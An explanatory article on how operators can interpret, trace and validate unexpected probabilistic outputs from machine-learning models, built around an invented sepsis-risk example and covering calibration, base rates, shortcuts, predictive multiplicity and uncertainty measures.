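# Explaining and validating probabilistic machine-learning outputs that operators find unexpected

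## What a probabilistic output says, and what makes one unexpected

Machine-learning models now support many decisions that people still make. Hospital software scores inpatients for sepsis risk, where sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. Forecasters consult computed storm tracks before they issue coastal warnings, and judges receive scores for the chance that a defendant will reoffend. These models usually return a *probabilistic output*, which is a prediction in the form of a probability, a range or a distribution instead of a single answer. The *operator* is the person who receives the output and decides what to do.

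Sometimes the output differs from what the operator would have predicted from what they know. Such an *unexpected output* can come from a mistyped blood pressure or from a danger the operator has missed, and the operator can't tell which from the number alone. Explaining and validating the output means finding out where it came from, whether similar numbers have matched events in the past, and how much it should count in the decision.

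### Probabilities, ranges and ensembles

The simplest probabilistic output is a class probability. The model divides a total of 1 among a fixed set of possible answers, so if the answers are sepsis and no sepsis, 0.40 for sepsis leaves 0.60 for no sepsis. For a quantity such as tomorrow's river level, a model can instead give an interval, such as 3.1 to 3.8 metres with 90% probability. An interval can also surround a probability. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of a program used in civil commitment cases to assess a person's risk of becoming violent. The program might put the likelihood of a violent act between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26. The person will either commit the act or not, so the range can only describe uncertainty about the rate.

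An *ensemble* is a set of model runs, or of different models, whose differing predictions show a range of possibilities. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics-based weather model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions. On 1 July 2025, it added a machine-learned ensemble, also of 51 runs, to its daily operations (ECMWF, 2025). The share of an ensemble's predictions that include an event gives a raw estimate of the event's probability. If 17 of the 51 predicted storm tracks cross a given stretch of coast, the raw estimate is one in three.

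### A patient at 0.40

The following example and its figures are invented. On a hospital ward, a model computes each patient's probability of developing sepsis within 24 hours. The ward average is 2%, and the software raises an alert at 5% or above. The model gives 40% for a patient the nurse has just seen. The patient looks well, and the nurse is not worried.

Real systems of this kind are common, but their outputs can be harder to interpret. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not an absolute probability, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction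 Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) points out. The output in the invented ward is at least intended as a real probability. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set its alert at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a score of 30 would have raised an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

The alert is a simple rule applied to the model's output, and it fires when the probability is 0.05 or higher. This discards most of the information, since 0.06 and 0.40 produce the same alert. If the probabilities are right, 19 out of 20 patients exactly at the threshold will not develop sepsis, so an alert does not mean that sepsis is likely. A hospital might still choose such a low threshold because an extra check takes little effort and a missed case can be fatal. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* describes thresholds as trade-offs that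 depend on the care setting and its resources.

Most alerts from such systems are therefore false. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are followed by the event, and Wong and colleagues found values from 13% to 26% at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases. In three hospitals around Boston, with the alert threshold at 25, Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 14.5% of the hospital stays that crossed it, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the figure fell to about 4%. A nurse who has worked with a system like this has learned, correctly, that most alerts are false, and the 0.40 arrives through the same channel as those alerts.

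### Why one outcome settles so little

The model assigned a probability of 0.40 to sepsis and 0.60 to no sepsis, so neither outcome would be unlikely. If the patient goes home the next day without sepsis, that alone does not show that the model was wrong.

The meaning of a predicted probability becomes clear only when someone counts outcomes across many cases. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that although a single event either happens or does not, about 60 of every 100 events predicted at 0.6 should occur, and about 90 of every 100 predicted at 0.9. By the same reasoning, about 40 of every 100 patients who receive a prediction of 0.40 should develop sepsis, but the prediction does not identify which ones.

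A single prediction can be scored with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best score on average only if they state the probability they actually believe. Under the usual rules, 0.40 scores better than 0.02 if the patient develops sepsis and worse if not, so one outcome provides some information. But after any single outcome, a prediction of 1 or 0 would have scored best, so no single outcome can favour 0.40 over every other probability. Höltgen stresses that these rules exist to compare forecasters who issue predictions repeatedly. A single outcome can refute a prediction only if the stated probability was 0 or 1, as when a patient given a probability of 0 develops sepsis.

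More data would not make it possible to verify the probability given for this particular patient. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that when no two cases share exactly the same inputs, no test on a finite dataset can verify that a deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, assigns each individual even approximately the right probability. Nobody else has this patient's exact combination of age, pulse, blood results and history, and this patient will have only one outcome.

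It is therefore unclear in what sense the 0.40 belongs to the patient. For Höltgen, every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a choice of which facts about the situation to use and a function that turns those facts into a number. Changing either one can change the probability. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. That figure presumably came from data on women with the same gene mutation, and a method that used more facts about her might have given a different one.

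Dawid makes precise how a probability depends on the forecaster's information. Suppose a sound forecaster assigns 0.40 to a set of cases, and a second sound forecaster with the same information and more assesses all of them. The second forecaster's probabilities will vary from case to case but average 0.40 over a long run. Some of the ward's 0.40 patients may therefore be at much lower risk than others, and a nurse at the bedside may be able to tell which. In the interviews and surveys behind *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, health professionals named visible bedside cues, expertise and intuition as their advantages over alert systems. But the argument does not justify leaving the decision to the nurse, because the nurse does not have all the model's information. For example, the record may show a slow drift in the laboratory results that the nurse is not aware of.

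### Three events that people confuse

An output is unexpected when it doesn't match the operator's own prediction. The mismatch occurs before anyone knows the outcome, and it depends on the operator. A colleague who had noticed the patient shivering might not be surprised by 0.40.

An unlikely outcome is a mismatch between the model's output and the event. For example, a patient given a 0.02 probability of sepsis may develop it. This alone is not a sign of error, since one in 50 such patients should develop sepsis. Neither outcome for the invented patient would be a clear example. If the patient stays well, the nurse may feel vindicated, but the model had given that outcome the higher probability.

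A run-to-run change is a mismatch between the output and the previous output for the same event. Weather forecasters have studied this most closely. *Jumpiness*, a page in ECMWF's user guide, distinguishes a *jump* (forecasts of 17, 16, 15 and then 22°C for the same day) from a *flip-flop*, in which successive runs alternate between higher and lower values, and from a *trend*. *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) describes flip-flops in the forecasts for Hurricane Laura. Between 22 and 24 August 2020, successive ECMWF ensembles alternated between the western and the central Gulf coast as the most likely landfall. The storm came ashore in Louisiana on 27 August.

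Large changes are routine at that range. Over the 2019–21 Atlantic seasons, Richardson and colleagues found that an ensemble's average position shifted sideways by about 80–90 km between a forecast for five days ahead and its update 12 hours later. They found no link between jumpiness and skill, and they advise users to judge confidence by the ensemble's spread instead. ECMWF explains that forecasts have to change as new observations arrive in order to improve.

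Consistency between successive forecasts is less reassuring than it seems. In rain records from Volkel in the Netherlands, which ECMWF reproduces, rain fell in 47% of the 43 cases where the two latest of three runs had forecast it and the earliest had not. It fell in 44% of the 27 cases where the runs had gone rain, dry, rain. Rain was more likely when all three runs had forecast it, falling in 74% of cases. A sepsis score that the software recomputes every 15 minutes can change 96 times a day, and a jump from 0.03 to 0.40 may only reflect a new blood result.

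### From control rooms and cockpits

Operators faced this problem before machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants in which a computer controlled the process and a person monitored it. The owners had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, but they then asked the operator to check that it was working, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". It was also unclear whose decision should stand if the two differed. According to Bainbridge, an operator who disagrees with the computer needs to trace back through its decisions to find where they diverged, which is possible only if the computer works by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow. At one plant she knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

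Research on airliners uses the term *automation surprise* for situations in which the automatic flight system does something, or fails to do something, that the crew did not expect (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997, *Automation surprises*). *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions pilots asked when this happened, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Crews mostly discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through its target altitude without levelling off, and seldom from the displays. The danger was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding command, the crew had gaps in their understanding of it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Designers often replied that the system had "performed as designed",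 but Woods and Sarter thought the failure lay in the coordination between crew and machine.

When an autopilot fails to descend, a fact such as the mode it was in usually explains why, and a pilot who learns the rule will know what to expect. The sepsis model is probabilistic, so the nurse could understand it perfectly, see the patient stay well, and still have no evidence of a malfunction. The model may simply have performed as designed. Some surprising outputs are also part of the model's value to the hospital, since a model whose output always matched the nurse's guess would add nothing to the nurse's judgement. The aim therefore has to be to sort unexpected outputs rather than eliminate them.

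### Trust, reliance, calibration and discrimination

*Trust* is an attitude, and *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) defines its level as how far a person believes the outputs to be correct or useful for the task. *Reliance* is behaviour, specifically how far the person's decision follows the output. A nurse may distrust a model's score and still call a doctor because the protocol requires it. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, several nurses described staff who suspected that a patient was deteriorating but did not act because the score had not crossed its threshold. An *override* is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

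*Calibration* and *discrimination* describe the model. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with how often the event happens. It can be calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. Dawid imagines a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains on half of all days. A program that printed 0.02 for every patient on the ward would also be calibrated if the event happened to 2% of them.

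That program lacks discrimination, which is how well the scores rank patients who develop sepsis above those who do not. Researchers often report discrimination as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Epic model reached 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. A model can also rank well but be badly calibrated. Halving every score on the ward would not change the ranking or the AUC, but the patient at 0.40 would appear at 0.20.

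### What the nurse would need to know

The patient still looks well and the screen still shows 0.40. Working out what the number is worth means asking, in roughly this order:

- Did the 0.40 come from a faulty entry, from a weakness in the model, or from something real that the nurse has not noticed?
- Would an equally accurate model have given the same patient 0.10, or 0.60?
- Which facts in the record took this patient from the ward's 2% to 40%?
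- Does that explanation describe what the model actually computed, or does it merely sound right to a nurse?
- Of earlier patients with a probability near 0.40, did about 40 in 100 develop sepsis?
- How many did so among those about whom the nurse was not worried?
- When experienced people in other fields have overruled a model, how often were they right?
- Will the number and its explanation change what the nurse does, and for the better?
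- What should the screen show, and what should the ward require the nurse to do next?
- If a language model had produced the 0.40 along with a paragraph of reasons, would either deserve the same weight?

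## Finding the cause of an unexpected output

Whatever produced the 0.40, the nurse should first look at the patient again. Someone can trace the number in the meantime. Seven causes are worth checking, starting with the easiest to rule out. Anyone with access to the record can compare the inputs with the chart. Checking whether an equally accurate model would have given a different answer takes a developer and some computing time. Checking whether the operator expects too much of the model can take months of outcome data.

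| Cause | How it produces the output | Telltale sign | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | A wrong unit, a gap, an old value or another patient's result enters the calculation | A sudden jump, or a value that doesn't fit the patient | Compare the values the model received with the chart and the patient |
| Changed model version | New software scores the same record differently | Many patients' scores shift on the same day | Run the old and new versions on one record |
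| A different question | The model predicts another event, period or treatment situation than the operator has in mind | The same disagreement recurs for a whole type of patient | Read how the developers defined the outcome |
| Shortcut | The model relies on something that merely accompanied the outcome in the training data | The score follows what staff do more than how the patient is | Change the suspect input alone and recompute |
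| Unfamiliar case | The training data held few or no similar cases | The patient is unusual in age, illness or treatment | Look for similar patients in the training data |
| Predictive multiplicity | Arbitrary choices during training affect the number | Equally accurate models give different numbers | Retrain the model several times and compare |
| Mistaken expectation | The operator lacks a fact, or misjudges how often a good model's alerts are false | The output passes the other checks | Re-examine the patient, and count outcomes after past alerts |

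### Faulty inputs and changed versions

A model uses whatever values it receives, and a wrong value often looks plausible. Lactate builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. Some laboratories report it in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre, so, for example, a normal result of 1.2 in the first unit is about 11 in the second. If the sepsis model expects millimoles per litre and receives the 11, it will calculate the risk as if the patient were gravely ill.

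Missing values cause subtler trouble, because the software has to replace them with something. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) analysed the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, in which a 0 could stand for a measurement that staff had not taken or had assumed to be normal. The heart rate was 0 for 91% of the patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A model can handle this code as long as the hospital keeps using it. If a new monitor began to send a true heart rate of 80, the model would have to produce a risk for a value absent from its training data.

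Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026), a study of models that predict deaths in intensive care, lists several in the researchers' own software. The software filled gaps in the data one way in training and another way in use, and this mismatch changed the AUC by 0.13 on one outside dataset. It also read two laboratory variables from the wrong source fields. None of the faults raised an error, and the researchers found them only by inspecting the software's output.

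*DEPLOYR* (2023) describes 12 models that ran silently in a live hospital system, meaning on current patients but without using the results in their care. The AUC was generally several percentage points lower than on past records. One possible reason was that the live software could not access some of the archived data items at the moment of prediction. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (2024) reports unexpectedly many gaps in the key variables after an 84-variable model for leukaemia patients was connected to a hospital record system in Denmark.

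To test for a faulty input, someone has to compare the values the model received with the patient's chart, checking the unit, the time and the patient's name. Hospitals can also catch some faults before they reach a ward. *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* (2026) recommends software that stops with an error when it finds an unknown column or value, instead of silently dropping it. It also recommends checking every month that the software outputs as many rows as it received, a check that caught two bugs during development.

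A new model version can change a patient's score even when the patient has not changed. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) compared the patients that older and newer models placed in the high-risk group. Among models of cardiovascular risk, the overlap was 49.6% when both models predicted the same outcome and 14.2% when they predicted different ones. Different groups had built these models, so an update from a single vendor may change the high-risk group less. If scores shifted across the whole ward on the day of an update, the hospital can check whether the update was the cause by running both versions on the same record. To do this, it must have kept the old version and stored a version number with every score.

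### A number that answers another question

Developers train a model on an *outcome label*, the recorded event that counts as a yes, which may differ from what the name on the screen suggests. *Validation is not enough* (2026) describes a hospital system for "early clinical deterioration" whose label is transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A patient can get worse without a transfer, and a transfer may depend on whether a bed is free. An output can also seem wrong if the operator overlooks the period it covers. The invented ward's model predicts sepsis within the next 24 hours, so a patient looking well now does not show that the prediction is wrong.

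Treatment's influence on an output is harder to see. A doctor considering a blood thinner needs to know the risk of a clot without the drug and the risk of bleeding with it (*A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes*, 2025). A model that simply learns from ordinary hospital records instead estimates the risk under whatever treatment similar patients usually received. In one well-known case, this nearly led to a dangerous mistake.

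In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight. The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

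Pneumonia patients with asthma really had died less often than other patients, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the prediction of low risk to decide whom to send home would have withheld from these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, so the networks might have learned a similar pattern for them. The project chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

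Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so that a person can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression. It again rated asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that early or intensive treatment explained those patterns too, but had not confirmed it. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use. The model gives the right answer to an insurer that wants to know how many customers with asthma will die under usual care.

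A commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care had a similar fault. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the score's inputs and outputs, and the patients' later outcomes, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

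The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and its cost predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest obstacles such as transport and work, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination as possible reasons for the lower costs.

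A doctor surprised by a low score for a visibly ill Black patient would have had good reason to be, but checking the scores against costs would not have revealed the problem. Doctors had a say in enrolment, but their judgement did little to correct it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection at the same enrolment rate within each score band would have given 18.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable, while selection by predicted chronic illness within those bands would have given 26.9%.

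The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, leaving the inputs and the training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

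### Shortcuts and unfamiliar cases

A *shortcut* is a feature that accompanies the outcome in the training data but is not what the developers wanted the model to detect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the marks predicted cancer very well in the training images but would not help with a patient whom no doctor had yet assessed.

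Hospital records contain less visible marks of the same kind. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that estimates a patient's risk of acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose this injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have it measured in a routine set of morning tests, but those who need closer watching may also be tested at other hours. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it therefore reveal something about what the staff already suspect.

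The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, which performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. They then shifted all the times in the test records by a fixed amount, and in a further test they also removed blood results not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and differed more between versions. Two versions differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, yet altering the records changed their decisions for mostly different patients and times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without time information, and so without that shortcut, did just as well on the ordinary test data.

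Performance may have fallen partly because real medical information was lost. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day and that the other blood results also carry information about the patient. But this loss would not easily explain the differences between near-identical versions.

If the model uses a shortcut, the ward patient's score of 0.40 could partly reflect a colleague's concern. For example, a colleague who was uneasy about the patient might have ordered blood tests at 3 a.m., and the order might have raised the score. A nurse who then treated the score as independent support for the colleague's view would be counting the same concern twice. A developer can test for this shortcut by changing only the time of the order and recomputing the score. Attribution methods, which divide a prediction among its inputs, can suggest which inputs to change.

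If a patient is unlike those in the training data, the model still returns an estimate, but with little data to support it. In the pneumonia data, the model's estimate of risk appeared to fall for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop was probably not real, because the data included very few patients over 95. The ward can ask the developers whether the training data included patients of the same age, with the same illness and treatment. Software can also automatically flag many patients who are unlike those in the training data.

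### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when the inputs are right and the patient is ordinary, the 0.40 may depend on choices unrelated to the patient. A neural network usually starts training with random values and works through its examples in random order, so a different random seed produces a different network. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a set of equations with too many unknowns. For example, 3 and 7 satisfy x + y = 10, but so do 5 and 5, so the equation alone doesn't determine x and y.

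*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally accurate models give different outputs for the same person. The statistician Leo Breiman described the underlying idea in 2001 as the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Predictive multiplicity can affect numerical forecasts as well as yes-or-no predictions. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) examines forecasts of quantities over time, where equally accurate models can predict different paths.

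The choice of model can affect predictions for many people. In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five kinds of model to predict deaths among 4,377 covid-19 patients in Brazilian hospitals. All five had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86. They all classified the same 66.5% of test patients correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. For the remaining 22%, whether the classification was right depended on which model was used.

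Much smaller differences between models can also change an output. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of a network for each of 20 combinations of medical image type and network type. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 networks differed significantly in accuracy from the best in their group, in a statistical test. The share of images on which the copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one network type on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. An image counted towards this share if even one of the 50 copies disagreed with the rest, so the 50% does not mean that half the diagnoses were random.

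This also helps explain why a model update can surprise people. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a smaller network with a larger one, average accuracy on X-rays stayed at about 83%, but about 5% of the images moved into or out of the group on which all 50 copies agreed.

For probabilities, the size of the difference also matters. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained each of several models 100 times and measured the range that held the middle 95% of each patient's predictions. They first used simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. When they retrained on fresh samples of 500 patients, the range for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5 was 26 percentage points wide for a logistic regression and 49 for a neural network with two hidden layers. With samples of 5,000, the ranges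 shrank to 8 and 15 points.

Miller and Blume also kept the training data fixed and changed only the random seed. With 500 training patients, the neural network's range was then about 14 points. The logistic regression did not change, because they fitted it by a method without random steps. They describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new training data, but in this instance the 14-point range was much smaller than the 49-point range from changing the training patients.

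Whether such differences change a decision depends on the threshold. Miller and Blume measure this with a *flip rate*, the share of pairs of retrained models whose outputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the ward's developers retrain the sepsis model ten times, and for some patient seven outputs are above the alert threshold of 0.05 and three are below. Ten models form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of those disagree, so the flip rate is 47%. For the patient at 0.40, the retrained models' outputs might range from 0.10 to 0.60. All of them would still raise the alert, so the flip rate would be zero, although a doctor might respond quite differently to 0.10 and 0.60.

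A small difference between models' probabilities can put a patient on different sides of a threshold, while a larger one may not. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) describes five models built to detect blood clots in the leg, three of which had an AUC of 0.84. Those three gave one patient probabilities of 0.028, 0.012 and 0.011, on either side of the threshold of 0.02. Another patient received 0.36 from a logistic regression and 0.03 from a less accurate model, both above the threshold.

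*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that calibrated models can still give conflicting predictions for the same person. Models can also give different probabilities even when their yes-or-no classifications match. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* (2026) compared models tuned to different measures of performance. Many gave very different individual probabilities, although more than 70% of the classifications agreed.

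Multiplicity, unlike a wrong unit, may leave nothing to correct. If ten equally good models give the patient probabilities ranging from 0.10 to 0.60, the ward learns that the figure of 0.40 is less precise than it looks. Close agreement would rule out multiplicity as the explanation but would not prove the models right. For example, all five covid-19 models were wrong about the same 11.5% of patients.

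### When the operator's expectation is wrong

The mistake may also be the nurse's. The nurse may have missed something, which they can check by looking again at the record and the patient. Or they may misjudge how often a good model's alerts should be false, which depends heavily on how common the event is (its *base rate*).

Suppose the ward's alert has a *sensitivity* of 80%, which means that it fires for 80% of the patients who develop sepsis. Suppose its *specificity* is 90%, which means that it stays silent for 90% of those who do not. With the ward's average risk of 2%, 1,000 patients divide as follows:

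- 20 patients develop sepsis. The alert fires for 16 of them and misses 4.
- 980 patients do not develop sepsis. The alert fires for 98 of them and stays silent for 882.

The positive predictive value is therefore:

16 / (16 + 98) = 16 / 114 ≈ 14%

The alert was right about 898 of the 1,000 patients, but 98 of its 114 alarms were false. The nurse has to respond to the alarms and has no reason to notice the 882 cases where the alert correctly stayed off, so a sound model looks wrong to the nurse about six times out of seven.

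The alerts are still informative. A patient with an alert has a 14% risk of sepsis, seven times the ward average, while only 4 of the 886 patients without an alert (less than 0.5%) develop it. For half the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.4%.

The proportion of a model's positive results that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. In the thrombosis study, the neural network built by Yusufujiang and colleagues had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 75%. Because 19% of the patients had a clot, 43% of its positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 2% had a clot, only about 6% would be correct.

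A nurse who expects most alerts from a good model to be true will lose faith in it too soon. But a nurse who has learned to discount all alerts equally will underestimate the risk to the patient at 0.40. If the model is calibrated, the probabilities of the 114 patients with alerts average about 0.14, so this patient's risk is much higher than the average for that group. The ward can test both nurses' expectations by counting what happened to earlier patients with similar scores, as researchers have done for real sepsis models.

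### When to stop looking

Someone who searches a patient's record for a flaw may well find one, and it may have nothing to do with the score. The search should end only when introducing the suspected cause reproduces the output and removing it makes the output disappear. Suppose the lactate was in the wrong unit. If a developer corrects it and the score drops from 0.40 to 0.03, then enters the wrong figure again and the score returns to 0.40, the unit error caused the unexpected score. If the correction had lowered the score only to 0.35, the unit error would have been real but would not have explained the unexpected score, and the search would have to continue.

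The care-management study came close to this standard. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way but on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. So the cost label reproduced the problem, while a health label greatly reduced it. In the manufacturer's data, 16% of the excess illness remained after the change of label, perhaps partly because the new index still included cost.

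The evidence in the asthma case is less complete. Removing the asthma term from the model removes the low rating, which shows where in the model the rating came from but not why the patients with asthma survived. They had usually gone straight to intensive care, which would explain their survival, but testing this directly would have meant withholding that care from some of them. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

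If no suspected cause passes, the ward should record the output as unexplained and continue to take the 0.40 into account. An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that the software is sound. The intensive-care researchers who found several silent faults in their own software wrote that they could not rule out others of the same kind.

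## Measuring how uncertain the model is

Even if the search finds nothing wrong with the patient's record, the 0.40 may be more or less certain than it looks. To find out, the ward's developers could train five versions of the sepsis model from different random seeds and run the patient's record through each. The five probabilities might be 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.65, or 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. Both sets average 0.40, so a screen that shows only the average would look the same for either.

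All members of the tight ensemble estimate the rate of sepsis among such patients at close to 40% (0.38 to 0.42), but it is uncertain whether this patient will develop it. In the spread ensemble, the estimates range from 0.15 to 0.65, so the rate itself is uncertain.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty that would remain with the same inputs, even with unlimited training data. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but be very unsure of that estimate because data is lacking.

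Adding an input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though more training data with the same inputs cannot. For example, a new lactate result might move the patient's probability from 0.40 to 0.10 or 0.80. So the nurse can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty by ordering a test, while reducing epistemic uncertainty is mostly a job for the developers. The same variability can also count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the type of model and the inputs it uses, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

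### Putting a number on disagreement

The usual way to separate the two starts from *entropy*, a measure of how open an outcome is. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is in bits. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. For an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged probability splits exactly into two parts:

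total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Both ensembles have an average predicted probability of 0.40, so both have a total entropy of H(0.40) = 0.971 bits. In the spread ensemble, the members' own entropies are 0.610, 0.811, 0.971, 0.993 and 0.934, which average 0.864. The remaining 0.107 bits come from disagreement between the members.

| | Spread ensemble (0.15 to 0.65) | Tight ensemble (0.38 to 0.42) |
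|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.864 bits | 0.970 bits |
| Disagreement | 0.107 bits | 0.001 bits |

Researchers usually read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the average entropy is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone knew which model was right. The disagreement term, also called *mutual information*, is how much that knowledge would reduce the uncertainty, on average.

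One version gives the patient a probability of 0.15 and another gives 0.65, yet the disagreement is only 0.107 bits, or 11% of the total. Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar criticism, that mutual information can stay low when the members' predictions are all vague but differ from each other. A doctor would probably learn more from the range of 0.15 to 0.65 than from the figure in bits.

For a numerical prediction, variances take the place of entropies. Suppose five models predict tomorrow's river level as 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of the models' variances is 0.04, and the variance of the five predictions is 0.02. The total variance is therefore 0.06, a third of which comes from disagreement between the models.

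The split matters because the nurse usually has options other than acting at once, such as calling a doctor or repeating the observations in half an hour. An independent judgement is worth more when the model's own estimate is shaky. If the nurse had to act immediately, with no way to learn more, the split would matter little, since both ensembles give 0.40. The 2019 introduction concedes that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone forced to decide.

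### Bayesian models and Gaussian processes

A Bayesian method calculates a range of models instead of training repeatedly. It starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible version of the model a weight based on how plausible it is before any data arrive. It then raises the weights of the versions that fit the data and lowers the rest. The new weights are the *posterior*, and the method uses them to average the predictions of all versions into one prediction.

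The simplest case has a single unknown, the rate of sepsis among patients with similar records. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start and 4 of 10 earlier patients developed sepsis, 95% of the posterior lies between 0.17 and 0.69. If 400 of 1,000 did, it lies between 0.37 and 0.43. The additional patients remove most of the epistemic uncertainty, but the next patient's outcome is not much easier to predict, since the chance of sepsis is still about 40%.

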